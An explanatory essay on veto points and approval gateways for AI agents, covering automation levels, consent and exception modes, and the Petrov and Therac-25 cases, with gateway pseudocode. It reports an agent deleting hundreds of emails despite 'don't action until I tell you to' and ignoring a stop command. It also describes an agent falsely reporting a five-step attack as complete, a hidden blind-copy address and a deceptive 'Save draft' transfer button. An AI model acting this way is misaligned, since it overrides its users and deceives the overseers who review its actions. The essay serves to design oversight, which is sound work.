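# Human and automated vetoes over AI agents' high-consequence actions in real time

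## What a veto point is

A veto point is a step between an AI agent's request to act and the action itself, where a person, or a system standing in for a person, can reject the request. Software companies now build veto points into products that let AI systems delete records, change code or disconnect computers from a network. The question of how much control people should keep over machines is older, and engineers who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles had a scale for it by 1978.

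### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that watches its network for intruders. One night, the server that holds the wards' medication orders starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The system's analysis indicates that an attacker controls the server, and the system requests permission to disconnect it. The analysis may be right, or a supplier may have set up a new backup the day before and told nobody on the night shift.

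Suppose the software holds the request and shows it to the security officer on duty. She rings the supplier, learns about the backup and rejects the disconnection, so the wards are not disrupted.

If the disconnection has instead already begun when she looks up, she has very little time to interrupt it. Microsoft has published a timed log of a similar but smaller action, in which its Defender security software isolated a single workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company. The software selected isolation 102 seconds after the first alert, started it 14 seconds later and completed it 12 seconds after that. A person would have had 26 seconds to interrupt after the decision, or 12 after the command started. This is a vendor's account of one success, so it gives only a sense of scale. A hospital server has many more connections than a workstation, and an interruption halfway could leave it reachable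 from some wards but not others.

The officer might instead learn of the isolation afterwards. At QNET, the isolation had a built-in automatic release, and staff could also lift it by hand. The officer can likewise restore the server's connection, but she can't undo the doses that nurses gave late or from an outdated list.

Only the rejection before execution is a veto, because only that leaves the wards as they would have been without the request. Stopping the command midway is an abort, and reconnecting the server is a repair. Either may still be very useful, because the point of no return, after which stopping an action no longer prevents the harm, need not come when the command finishes. On a quiet ward, it might come twenty minutes later, when the next dose is due. Unlike a veto, though, an abort or a repair depends on that kind of luck to prevent harm.

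A veto carries its own risk. If the attacker was real, he could have copied records or spread to other machines while the officer was on the telephone.

### Agents, tool calls and interlocks

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a model set up so that its outputs change something outside itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configuration of four components: the model, the software around it (the "harness"), the environment in which its actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The setup matters as much as the model, because a weak model with an administrator's password can take down a network and a strong model with no credentials cannot. The harness gives the model information, offers it a set of operations and carries out the ones it selects, which is why *Externalization in LLM Agents*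 (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) locates constraints and control points in that layer.

A model usually acts through the harness by making a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and supplies its arguments. In the hospital, the operation might be "isolate device", and the arguments the server's identifier, the traffic to block and the duration. As Zhu and Cai point out, the service that receives the call can authenticate the caller, check the arguments and record the request. All of this is harder when an agent does the same thing by moving a mouse around a screen.

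An action request is a specific operation, with its exact arguments, that an agent asks to have executed. Most action requests arrive as tool calls. The arguments must be exact so that the reviewer knows what they are approving. For example, a reviewer who agrees that the agent should "deal with the intrusion" has not agreed to a response that stops medication orders for four hours.

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action until a stated condition holds. The term comes from machine engineering. A press that will not run while its guard is open has an interlock, as does a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test. A veto point works as an interlock if the action cannot happen until the review is over. Instructing the agent to ask first is weaker because the agent may fail to do so, so designers generally want something outside the agent to enforce the review.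 Analysts who had to carry out a machine's advice by hand also served as interlocks, though no one planned it.

The reviewer can be a person or a decision proxy, which is a rule set, model or other system that allows or rejects action requests in a person's place. GitHub's *About automation rationale and approvals* describes a very simple proxy for automated changes to the issues in a software project. Each change has a confidence rating, and the project sets a threshold. Changes rated below the threshold wait for a person. Those above it normally apply directly, unless someone has set the automation to only suggest changes. The threshold replaces the human reviewer for changes that apply directly, but it tests only confidence, and an agent can be confident about a change that would do a lot of damage if it were wrong.

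### High consequence and real time

Whether an action is high-consequence depends on how much would be lost if it were a mistake, whether anyone can undo it, and who else it affects. An action can be hard to undo even when the loss is small. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for a to-do list application, singles out bulk and irreversible changes for a person's confirmation. One of its examples is deleting 12 completed tasks, which qualifies because it is hard to reverse, though few people would call it a catastrophe.

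The hospital disconnection scores badly on all of them. A whole hospital may lose its medication orders for as long as the server is away. The server can be reconnected, but the effects on patients may not be reversible, so a reviewer who checks only whether the command can be undone is checking the wrong thing. The patients also had no part in the decision. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from the party that delegates authority, and argue that affected people need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy. A security officer who approves the disconnection speaks for the security team, but she can speak for the wards only if someone has told her what the server does.

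An operation's name is therefore a poor guide to its consequences. "Isolate device" is a modest step when the device is a salesperson's workstation, and the automatic isolation that Microsoft describes covers only workstations. It is also supposed to act only on verdicts that meet a 99% precision threshold. Even if the software achieves that, about one isolation in a hundred disconnects a machine that nobody had attacked, which a sales company can probably tolerate. A wrong disconnection does more harm when many other machines depend on the one isolated. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (DorFenigshtein, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, uses the term "critical assets" for systems that govern access, identity or sensitive data, and warns that an attacker who takes one over can disrupt the business on a large scale.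 Wrongly refusing to isolate such a system can therefore do great harm too, so the officer has no safe default.

"Real time" here means that the reviewer has to decide while the agent or the world is waiting, not within a particular number of seconds. When a to-do list automation pauses for an answer, only the automation waits, and if its owner replies the next morning, the task is delayed by a night. In the hospital, the attacker can keep going while the agent waits. An audit of last month's disconnections may be useful, but it isn't a real-time decision because nothing is waiting for the auditor to finish.

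### Ten levels of automation

Most writers on this subject start from a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale as part of a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. A paraphrase of the scale follows.

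| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 4 | Recommends a single option | Accepting or ignoring it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
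| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Vetoing, or letting the time run out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Thinking to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own logic calls for it | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it, and a designer can automate each of these at a different level. The hospital's agent might read network logs at level 10 and disconnect servers at level 5. It is therefore more useful to ask at what level an agent executes a particular action than how autonomous it is overall.

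Veto points belong at levels 5 and 6, because at lower levels the person still performs the action, and at higher levels the action has happened by the time the person hears of it.

### Consent mode and exception mode

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, match level 5 to what aviation researchers call management by consent, in which an action executes only after the reviewer approves it. They match level 6 to management by exception, in which the action executes unless the reviewer rejects it within a set time, called the veto window.

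Exception mode and consent mode can show the reviewer the same screen, with a description of the action, buttons to allow or reject it, and perhaps a clock. If nobody answers, the action goes ahead in exception mode and is held in consent mode. Let p be the chance that the reviewer answers in time, and r the chance that a reviewer who answers recognises a bad request. Exception mode stops a bad action only if the reviewer answers in time and recognises it, which has probability p × r. Consent mode stops it unless the reviewer answers in time and gets it wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − p × (1 − r). If the hospital's officer answers in time on 80% of occasions and recognises 90% of mistaken disconnections (both figures invented), exception mode stops 72% of the mistakes and consent mode 92%. The gap is always 1 − p, the chance of no answer in time, regardless of the reviewer's skill.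 However, consent mode also holds up 20% of justified disconnections, when a real intruder is on the server. The calculation also assumes that people judge equally well in both modes, which may not be true.

A time limit on approval can belong to either consent mode or exception mode, depending on what happens when it expires. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a product that builds agents, the owner can choose which actions need approval and how long the agent waits for a reply. If the agent refuses the action when the wait ends, it is in consent mode with a deadline, and if it executes the action, it is in exception mode. By default, a new agent in that product uses neither mode and executes every action immediately.

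Cummings and Mitchell built a simulator that shows how a veto window works. One operator supervised four drones on a bombing mission, and in the most automated version the computer armed and fired the weapons once preset conditions held. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a coloured box appeared beside that drone's timeline, and the operator could use it to veto the action. Sometimes a text message announced that a target was no longer on the list. If the operator failed to connect the message with the box, the drone destroyed a target that had been taken off the list.

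Twelve people took part, three for each of four versions. They destroyed eight wrong targets in total, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. The group with the veto window hit more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate amounts of automation, but so did the group with the least automation, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell take the result as a sign of complacency and doubt that exception mode is workable where a mistaken action would have very serious consequences. They may well be right, but three people per group is weak evidence. The experiment also had no version at level 5, so it doesn't show how consent mode would have performed on the same mission.

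In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent to exception mode, citing control as their main reason. Their preference moved towards exception mode when time pressure or workload was high, and when the task mattered less. Accepting a weaker check is sensible when stakes are low, but harder to justify under time pressure or high workload, since a busy reviewer is also more likely not to respond in time.

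### Monitoring and stop buttons

Two other arrangements are often mistaken for a veto. One is monitoring after the fact, at levels 7 to 9, where a person reads reports of what the system has done. This can lead to a repair or to better rules for next time, but it relies on people to notice problems. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews research in which people were poor at watching for rare critical events, and pilots who had handed a task to automation often checked it too little to notice problems. A veto point at least directs a particular person's attention to a specific action at a specific moment.

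The other is the stop button, which halts the agent or returns control to a person. It has no row on the scale because it acts on the whole system, not on a single request, and a designer can add one at any level. Nothing prompts the person to use it, so they have to notice for themselves that something is going wrong and then work out what to do. Olson treats monitoring and intervening as separate jobs, each with its own ways to fail, and describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. The copilot had engaged the go-around mode by accident, so the autopilot was trying to climb while the crew tried to land. The crew could have disengaged the autopilot, but they never worked out that it was the cause, and in that design pushing against the controls did not override it. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective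 control over an AI agent.

"Management by exception" sometimes means this looser arrangement too. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of imagined incidents in a future air traffic system, where aircraft would have more freedom over their flight paths and the controller would step in only for exceptions. Early intervention was hard to justify and added to the controller's workload, and late intervention was just as difficult. The controller had no timed prompt showing that a decision was due. Exception mode in the narrow sense gives the controller notice of a specific action before it executes and a known time in which to refuse it. An arrangement without that notice is monitoring with a stop button.

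### Three questions about any veto point

Holding a bad action for review achieves nothing if the reviewer fails to recognise it and approves it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios in which a clearance from air traffic control, or the way the automation carried it out, contained a conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

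A veto works only if the rejection arrives in time. At QNET, a person would have had 26 seconds between the software's decision and the completed isolation. The hospital's officer needed a telephone call.

Whether people can sustain the work may depend on how many requests they receive. The reviewer had one request that night and called the supplier about it. With two hundred requests, nearly all of them harmless, she would have had no time to call, and perhaps no reason to think of it.

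## The human analyst as an unwritten safety check

In an older arrangement, the hospital's software only gives advice. It sends the night analyst a message saying that an attacker probably controls the medication server and recommending isolation. She has to isolate the server herself, by looking it up in the inventory, logging in to the equipment that connects it to the network, finding the right port and shutting it off. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The hospital hired her to respond to intruders, but she also protects the wards from the software, because a bad recommendation can do no harm until she carries it out. She is an implicit interlock, a person whose ordinary role in carrying out a machine's advice stops bad actions, though nobody designed or measured that role as a safeguard.

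### What the analyst did besides following advice

To follow a recommendation to isolate "device 4471", the analyst first has to work out what the device is, and what she learns helps her judge whether the recommendation is plausible. She reads in the inventory that it is a server holding medication orders, and she sees on the network equipment that forty ward terminals are connected to it. The recommendation may look routine in her inbox but much less so by the time she has found the server's port.

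The analyst also knows things that aren't in any log. She may have seen the supplier's engineer in the corridor yesterday, or remember that the pharmacy runs a large export at the end of every month.

The analyst's slowness is also a safety check, even when she suspects nothing. Suppose that isolating a server by hand takes her ten minutes. In that time the supplier may ring back, or a colleague may recognise the unfamiliar address. She can also isolate only six machines an hour. If a faulty update made the software flag 400 healthy machines, she would have disconnected a handful before the wards started to complain, whereas an agent with the same access might have disconnected all of them.

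If the analyst is unconvinced, busy or asleep, the server stays connected without her having to write a refusal or overrule anyone. If she does isolate it, the command runs under her name and the ward manager will ask her about it in the morning, so she has a good reason to ring the supplier first.

These checks can slow the response to a real attack. When the attack is spreading, a limit of six machines an hour is a serious problem, and an analyst who worries about the ward manager may hesitate to isolate a machine that she should isolate at once.

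### What an approval button brings back

When the agent can isolate servers itself, nearly all of this disappears at once. The hospital can still hold somebody responsible afterwards, but that person may have had no part in the decision.

Suppose the hospital then adds a screen with a button to approve each isolation. In consent mode, where the system waits for the analyst's approval, this fully restores her ability to decline by doing nothing. In exception mode it doesn't, because the system acts unless she objects, so the isolation goes ahead if she is asleep.

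The button also lets her judge the request and use what she knows about the supplier. But she no longer looks up the server or finds its port, so she sees only what the request displays unless she looks for more. If the screen shows "device 4471", she may never learn about the forty terminals.

Requiring the analyst's approval does not restore the delay she once introduced, because the isolation runs at machine speed as soon as she clicks. It also restores little of the limit on how many actions can be taken, since she can click far faster than she can reconfigure a network, and an "approve all" button removes that limit entirely. Approval does put her name back on the record, but she may have to answer for a decision she considered for thirty seconds, on evidence the agent selected.

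A designer can reproduce some of these functions in software, such as by capping isolations at six an hour or delaying by ten minutes any request that affects a heavily connected server. These limits are probably better than the analyst's, because someone has set them deliberately and they stay the same on a busy night. The analyst's judgement and outside knowledge are much harder to reproduce.

### Petrov and the five missiles

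The best-known example of that judgement comes from a Soviet nuclear early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command there shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He correctly concluded that the warning was false.

Accounts of Stanislav Petrov's role differ. According to BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, his job was to register launches and report them to the Soviet leadership, and the protocol required him to base the decision on the computer readouts. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) states that his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main command centre. On that account, Petrov was at least partly a designed check, but his decision to set the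 readouts aside in favour of other things he knew was not part of the design.

His briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although the protocol treated their reports only as support. The alert had passed 28 or 29 stages of checking and carried the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. He also knew the system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time tuning the system's software, and adds that the system had gone into service before it was fully ready.

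It is doubtful that Petrov could have stopped the warning by doing nothing. Russia Matters reports that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues think this possible, since Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If so, the warning would have stood even if he had stayed silent. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but in the BBC's account he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters, reported a malfunction, and then waited 23 minutes to be sure. Reporting a malfunction is closer to vetoing a recommendation than to leaving it unanswered.

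He also bore the responsibility. He received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook and believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for flawed equipment.

Petrov's one success is little evidence that a human in the loop works, because a safeguard that worked only one time in twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing its first test. Petrov put the odds that night at 50-50. The outcome may also have depended on who was on duty. He told BBC News that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that he believed anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm.

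Adding other cases does not produce a rate either. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes several. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a Soviet attack while the Soviet leader was visiting New York. In 1979 computer errors showed 2,200 incoming missiles, and the United States prepared its bombers before radar and satellite reports contradicted the warning. These cases involved different people with different evidence, and the list does not count all the occasions on which someone might have made the wrong decision. The sample is also biased towards false alarms that ended safely, because one that led to nuclear war would have left few people to write about it.

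It is uncertain what Petrov prevented. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how a launch would have been authorised at the time. If he had confirmed the attack, someone above him might also have doubted it.

Sweeney also describes a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a Soviet submarine captain almost fired a nuclear torpedo. Firing required three officers to agree, and one refused. Unlike the analyst's discretion, this was an explicit veto in consent mode, so one refusal was enough to stop the launch whatever the captain believed.

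### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

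The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, and a rotating turntable had to place a target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors.

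In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, started a treatment, and the machine shut down after five seconds. The screen showed an "H-tilt" error, a treatment pause and "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", which was standard procedure. The machine paused again, and the operator kept pressing P until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

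The P key was in effect an approval button, because the machine had stopped and would not resume until a person pressed it. The operator could have refused at every pause, and it is easy to say in hindsight that they should have.

The operator, though, saw little reason to. Some error messages gave only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The "no dose" reading came from the same machine that was delivering the radiation. Patients provided independent evidence, but when a woman in Marietta, Georgia, said the machine had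 burned her, the technician replied that this was not possible.

AECL had also let operators skip typing the treatment data. In the first version of the software, they had to type it at the console, and the computer compared their entries with the settings they had made by hand on the machine. Operators complained that this took too long, so before installing the first unit AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner say that this made the machine easier to use but less safe. Typing the data had forced operators to look at it, much as finding the port forces the hospital's analyst to look at the server.

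Leveson and Turner stress the combination of technical and organisational failures behind the accidents and call the user interface "really a side issue". Careless button-pressing is not an adequate explanation. The most telling evidence they give is that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error behind two later Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the absence of injuries is hard to explain without the interlocks.

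After Hamilton, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, so that operators could no longer just press P. AECL instead cut the permitted number of retries from five to three, which did nothing about the reasons operators pressed the key. In 1987, after further accidents, AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and halt the beam after a single pulse, without needing an operator to recognise a fault. Leveson and Turner point out that the circuit was independent and protected against a wide range of hardware and software faults.

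The software's long harmless record made all this harder to see. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the case, and AECL mistook that reliability for safety. An operator who had pressed P many times without consequences had much the same evidence of safety.

### How the knowledge wears away

Petrov could doubt his machine partly because he knew it from working on it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to erode that kind of knowledge. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer do the ordinary work get out of practice, but still have to step in on the rare occasions when the work is unusually difficult. Bainbridge concluded that operators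 of highly automated systems need more training than before, although automation appears to leave them with less to do.

She also noted that if a designer hands a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster, a person can't check each decision in real time by working it out again. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The hospital's approval screen may therefore work best in its first year, when the officer using it has spent years isolating servers by hand and has a feel for which ones matter. Her successor may have done nothing but approve requests. The check would then be weaker, even with the same screen, button and written procedure.

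Bainbridge's paper presents an argument without an experiment. Endsley and Kiris tested a related idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching an automated system do worse when they suddenly have to take over from it. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. At the lowest level of automation, participants decided alone. At the intermediate levels, the program made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. At the highest level, it acted by itself. The program then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

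Participants took longer to decide after full automation than after working manually, and intermediate levels of automation slowed them less. Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Participants under automation noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

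This is fairly encouraging for approval buttons, since some involvement in the decision seems to preserve some understanding. But the experiment tested how people take over from a program that has stopped working, whereas the hospital's officer has to notice that a confidently worded, well-presented request is wrong. A short laboratory task can also show only a loss of understanding within a session, not the loss of skill over years that also worried Bainbridge.

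*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) raises similar concerns about AI agents. It applied three methods from safety engineering to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. The analysis assumed that people ordinarily reviewed the agent's code before adding it to the codebase, and that most commands outside a permitted list needed human approval. Even so, it found that delays could make a sound intervention useless, and that variations in everyday practice could gradually make the safeguards less independent. For example, it questioned whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code changes. The study is a structured thought exercise about software development, and it acknowledges that other analysts might identify different hazards. It still suggests where a hospital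 should look for problems, because a security team that reviews an agent's isolations faces the same pressures from delay and from gradual loss of independence.

An agent may also misreport what it did. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out on a five-step cyberattack, succeeds after only the first and last steps, and reports that it completed all five. An officer who relies on such an agent's summary is in the same position as the Hamilton operator who read "no dose". She needs at least one source of evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the network equipment's log or a call to the supplier.

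An agent's success can make this worse. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) describes a workshop where David Bates of Harvard worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University added that heavy reliance on AI, combined with less contact between people, can disrupt how they pass on expertise. These are expert opinions and weren't about security teams in particular, but Rahman's point applies directly to an analyst who hears in the corridor about the supplier's visit.

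### The two kinds of check compared

An analyst who acts on advice and a reviewer who answers an agent's requests differ in more than speed.

| | Implicit interlock | Explicit veto |
|---|---|---|
| Who must initiate the action | The person, by doing the work | The agent, by sending a request |
| What inaction does | Leaves the action undone | Blocks the action in consent mode; lets it run in exception mode |
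| What the person knows | Local knowledge, plus whatever the work brings to light | Local knowledge, plus what the request displays and what there is time to look up |
| Independence from the machine | Separate hands, but often the same sensors and analysis | Strong only if something outside the agent enforces the hold and supplies some of the evidence |
| Delay | The full time of manual work, for every action | The time to answer, then machine speed |
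| Record | Shows actions taken; usually misses advice ignored | Can show every request, answer and response time |
| Typical failure | A necessary action comes late or never, or the person follows bad advice | The person approves out of habit, or fails to answer within the veto window |

An explicit veto has the clear advantage of leaving a record. When an analyst under the earlier arrangement ignored a recommendation, the hospital usually could not tell whether she had a good reason or was simply away from her desk.

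### Strong safeguard or rubber stamp

Petrov rejected a warning that his equipment rated as highly reliable, which supports the view that the analyst was a strong safeguard. There is also evidence that she was already a rubber stamp, including the cases of the Hamilton operator, the pilots who let conflicting clearances through, and the Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003. All of these examples are about judgement, but much of the analyst's protective value probably came from something else.

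Suppose, using invented figures, that the software recommends 100 isolations in a night, ten of them wrong, and the analyst never questions any of them. Working by hand, she gets through 30. If the wrong ones are no more likely than the rest to reach the top of her list, she carries out three of them on average. With an approval button she might answer 95 requests, and if she approves them all, the agent carries out nine or ten wrong isolations. She would need fairly good judgement, rejecting about 68% of the wrong requests, to get back down to the three she averaged by hand without questioning any.

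An analyst who approves every request she reviews can still prevent a lot of harm, but she does so by leaving work undone. That includes 63 of the 90 justified isolations, compared with four or five with the button. A cap on the agent's actions would prevent the same harm and leave the same work undone without employing anyone, so the case for keeping a person has to rest on her judgement.

Petrov had a radar report that did not come from the satellites, and he understood the software, whereas the Hamilton operator had a screen that displayed "no dose". This suggests that access to independent evidence may matter more than vigilance. However, the cases also differ in how often the alarm went off, and an officer who had dismissed 40 missile warnings that day might have treated the next one differently. Two cases are not enough to tell which difference mattered.

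They also don't show how good the hospital's own analysts are. Without a record of the recommendations its analysts declined, the hospital can't compare their catch rate with the rates experimenters have measured for explicit review. A hospital whose software still only gives advice could measure that rate before it lets an agent act. It would need to log every recommendation for a few months, along with what the analyst did and why, and then work out which recommendations had been right.

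## How an action is intercepted, held and released

A hospital that lets its agent act has to make the agent wait for an answer before acting. The simplest way is to tell the agent to ask first, but in February 2026 this failed for someone who works in AI safety.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). The agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent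 had deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's own message to Yue mentioned hundreds of emails.

Yue said the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a session to fit the model's limited working memory, and the instruction was lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses detail. When Yue asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This seems to contradict her explanation, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and compaction would explain why the instruction worked on the small inbox and failed on the large one.

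The agent's commands went straight to the mailbox without a check for Yue's approval, so the outcome was the same whether the agent forgot the rule or ignored it. The agent later wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compaction, which makes forgetting less likely, but the model may still not follow it. An interlock on the mailbox would have held every deletion even if the agent had forgotten the rule, and Yue would have found a few hundred requests waiting for her.

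### From request to execution

The usual way to build such an interlock is a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials and stands between the agent and the systems it can change. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes one for business software that checks each request's format, the user's permissions, which part of the business the request affects, its risk, and whether it duplicates an earlier request. Pan and Hou, who built the gateway, claim that it is the only path by which their agents can affect the outside world and that bypassing it is architecturally impossible. That would stop being true as soon as somebody gave the agent a second set of credentials.

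The pseudocode below broadly follows a gateway that Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested.

```
on request(agent, operation, arguments):
    if agent is locked out: refuse
    action = resolve(operation, arguments)
    ruling = apply_rules(agent, action)
    if ruling is DENY:  log it and refuse
    if ruling is ALLOW: log it and execute(action)
    if ruling is HOLD:
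        save id, action, fingerprint(action), deadline, PENDING
        send card(action) to the reviewer
        give the agent only the id

on answer(id, reviewer, decision, signed_fingerprint):
    check the reviewer's identity and signature
    if the request is not PENDING or the deadline has passed: refuse
    if signed_fingerprint differs from the saved one: refuse
    log the reviewer, decision, time and card shown
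    if decision is REJECT:  mark REFUSED; count the denial
    if decision is APPROVE: mark APPROVED; set an expiry time

on release(id, operation, arguments):
    if fingerprint(resolve(operation, arguments)) differs
       from the saved one: refuse
    in one indivisible step:
        if not APPROVED or past expiry: refuse
        mark USED
    if conditions have changed: refuse
    execute(saved action, id) and log the result

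on deadline(id):
    if PENDING: mark REFUSED
```

Suppose the hospital has a second agent that pays invoices. At 10:02 it asks to pay £18,400 for invoice 2207 to Northfield, the supplier that set up the backup. (The name and the details are invented.) The agent has no bank password, so it can only send the request to the gateway.

The gateway first resolves the request, working out exactly what would happen. It looks up Northfield in the hospital's supplier register and finds an account number ending in 310. It then calculates a fingerprint, a short string derived from the full details that changes if any of them changes. The hospital's rules allow small payments to known suppliers, deny payments to anyone outside the register and hold the rest, so the gateway holds this one.

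The system saves the request to disk, because a request held only in memory is lost when the program restarts. Pan and Hou's system likewise rebuilds its state entirely from saved records after a restart, and a held action stays held. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the documentation for a service that runs agents, describes holds that can last for months without keeping the agent running.

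The finance officer receives a card on her phone with the amount, the supplier, the account number and the invoice. She approves it at 10:09, and the gateway records her decision. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging the reviewer, the reason and the time. Saving the card as well lets an investigator see exactly what she approved.

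At 10:11, before the payment has gone out, the agent reads an email saying that Northfield has changed banks. It returns to the gateway with the approved request's id and a new account number, ending in 882. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the gateway refuses to pay. If the agent submits the new details as a fresh request, the rules deny it because that account isn't in the register. The officer can then ring Northfield, on a number she already had, to ask whether it really has changed banks.

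If her approval had covered "the Northfield payment" in general, the money would have gone to the new account, and the record would have shown that she approved it.

The gateway adds very little delay. Kodathala and colleagues measured about 3.5 milliseconds to intercept and hold a request, and about the same to verify an approval. The officer's response took up nearly all of the seven minutes between request and approval.

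### What the reviewer sees

The agent's own description of the payment may not match what the gateway is about to execute. Showing the officer that description would take less work, but she could then approve a payment that differs from what she read.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, tested a confirmation card in a web browser operated by an AI agent. On one test page, a button labelled "Save draft" actually transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A conventional confirmation takes its wording from the button and asks the user to approve saving a draft. The card instead takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own window, where the web page can't alter it, and refusal is the default. It also warns the user about any recipient or amount they never mentioned.

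In 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no check, 72% with the conventional confirmation and 0% with the card. Agents completed legitimate tasks about as often with the card (78%) as with no check (80%). The reviewer was a program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% shows that the card flagged the attacks, but not how often a person would have heeded the warning.

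Kodathala and colleagues tried a similar card on 15 language models acting as reviewers. In one test, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients. Across all 23 dangerous requests, the card raised the catch rate from 30% to 98%. The false-block rate also rose, from zero to 16%, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text that only the card revealed.

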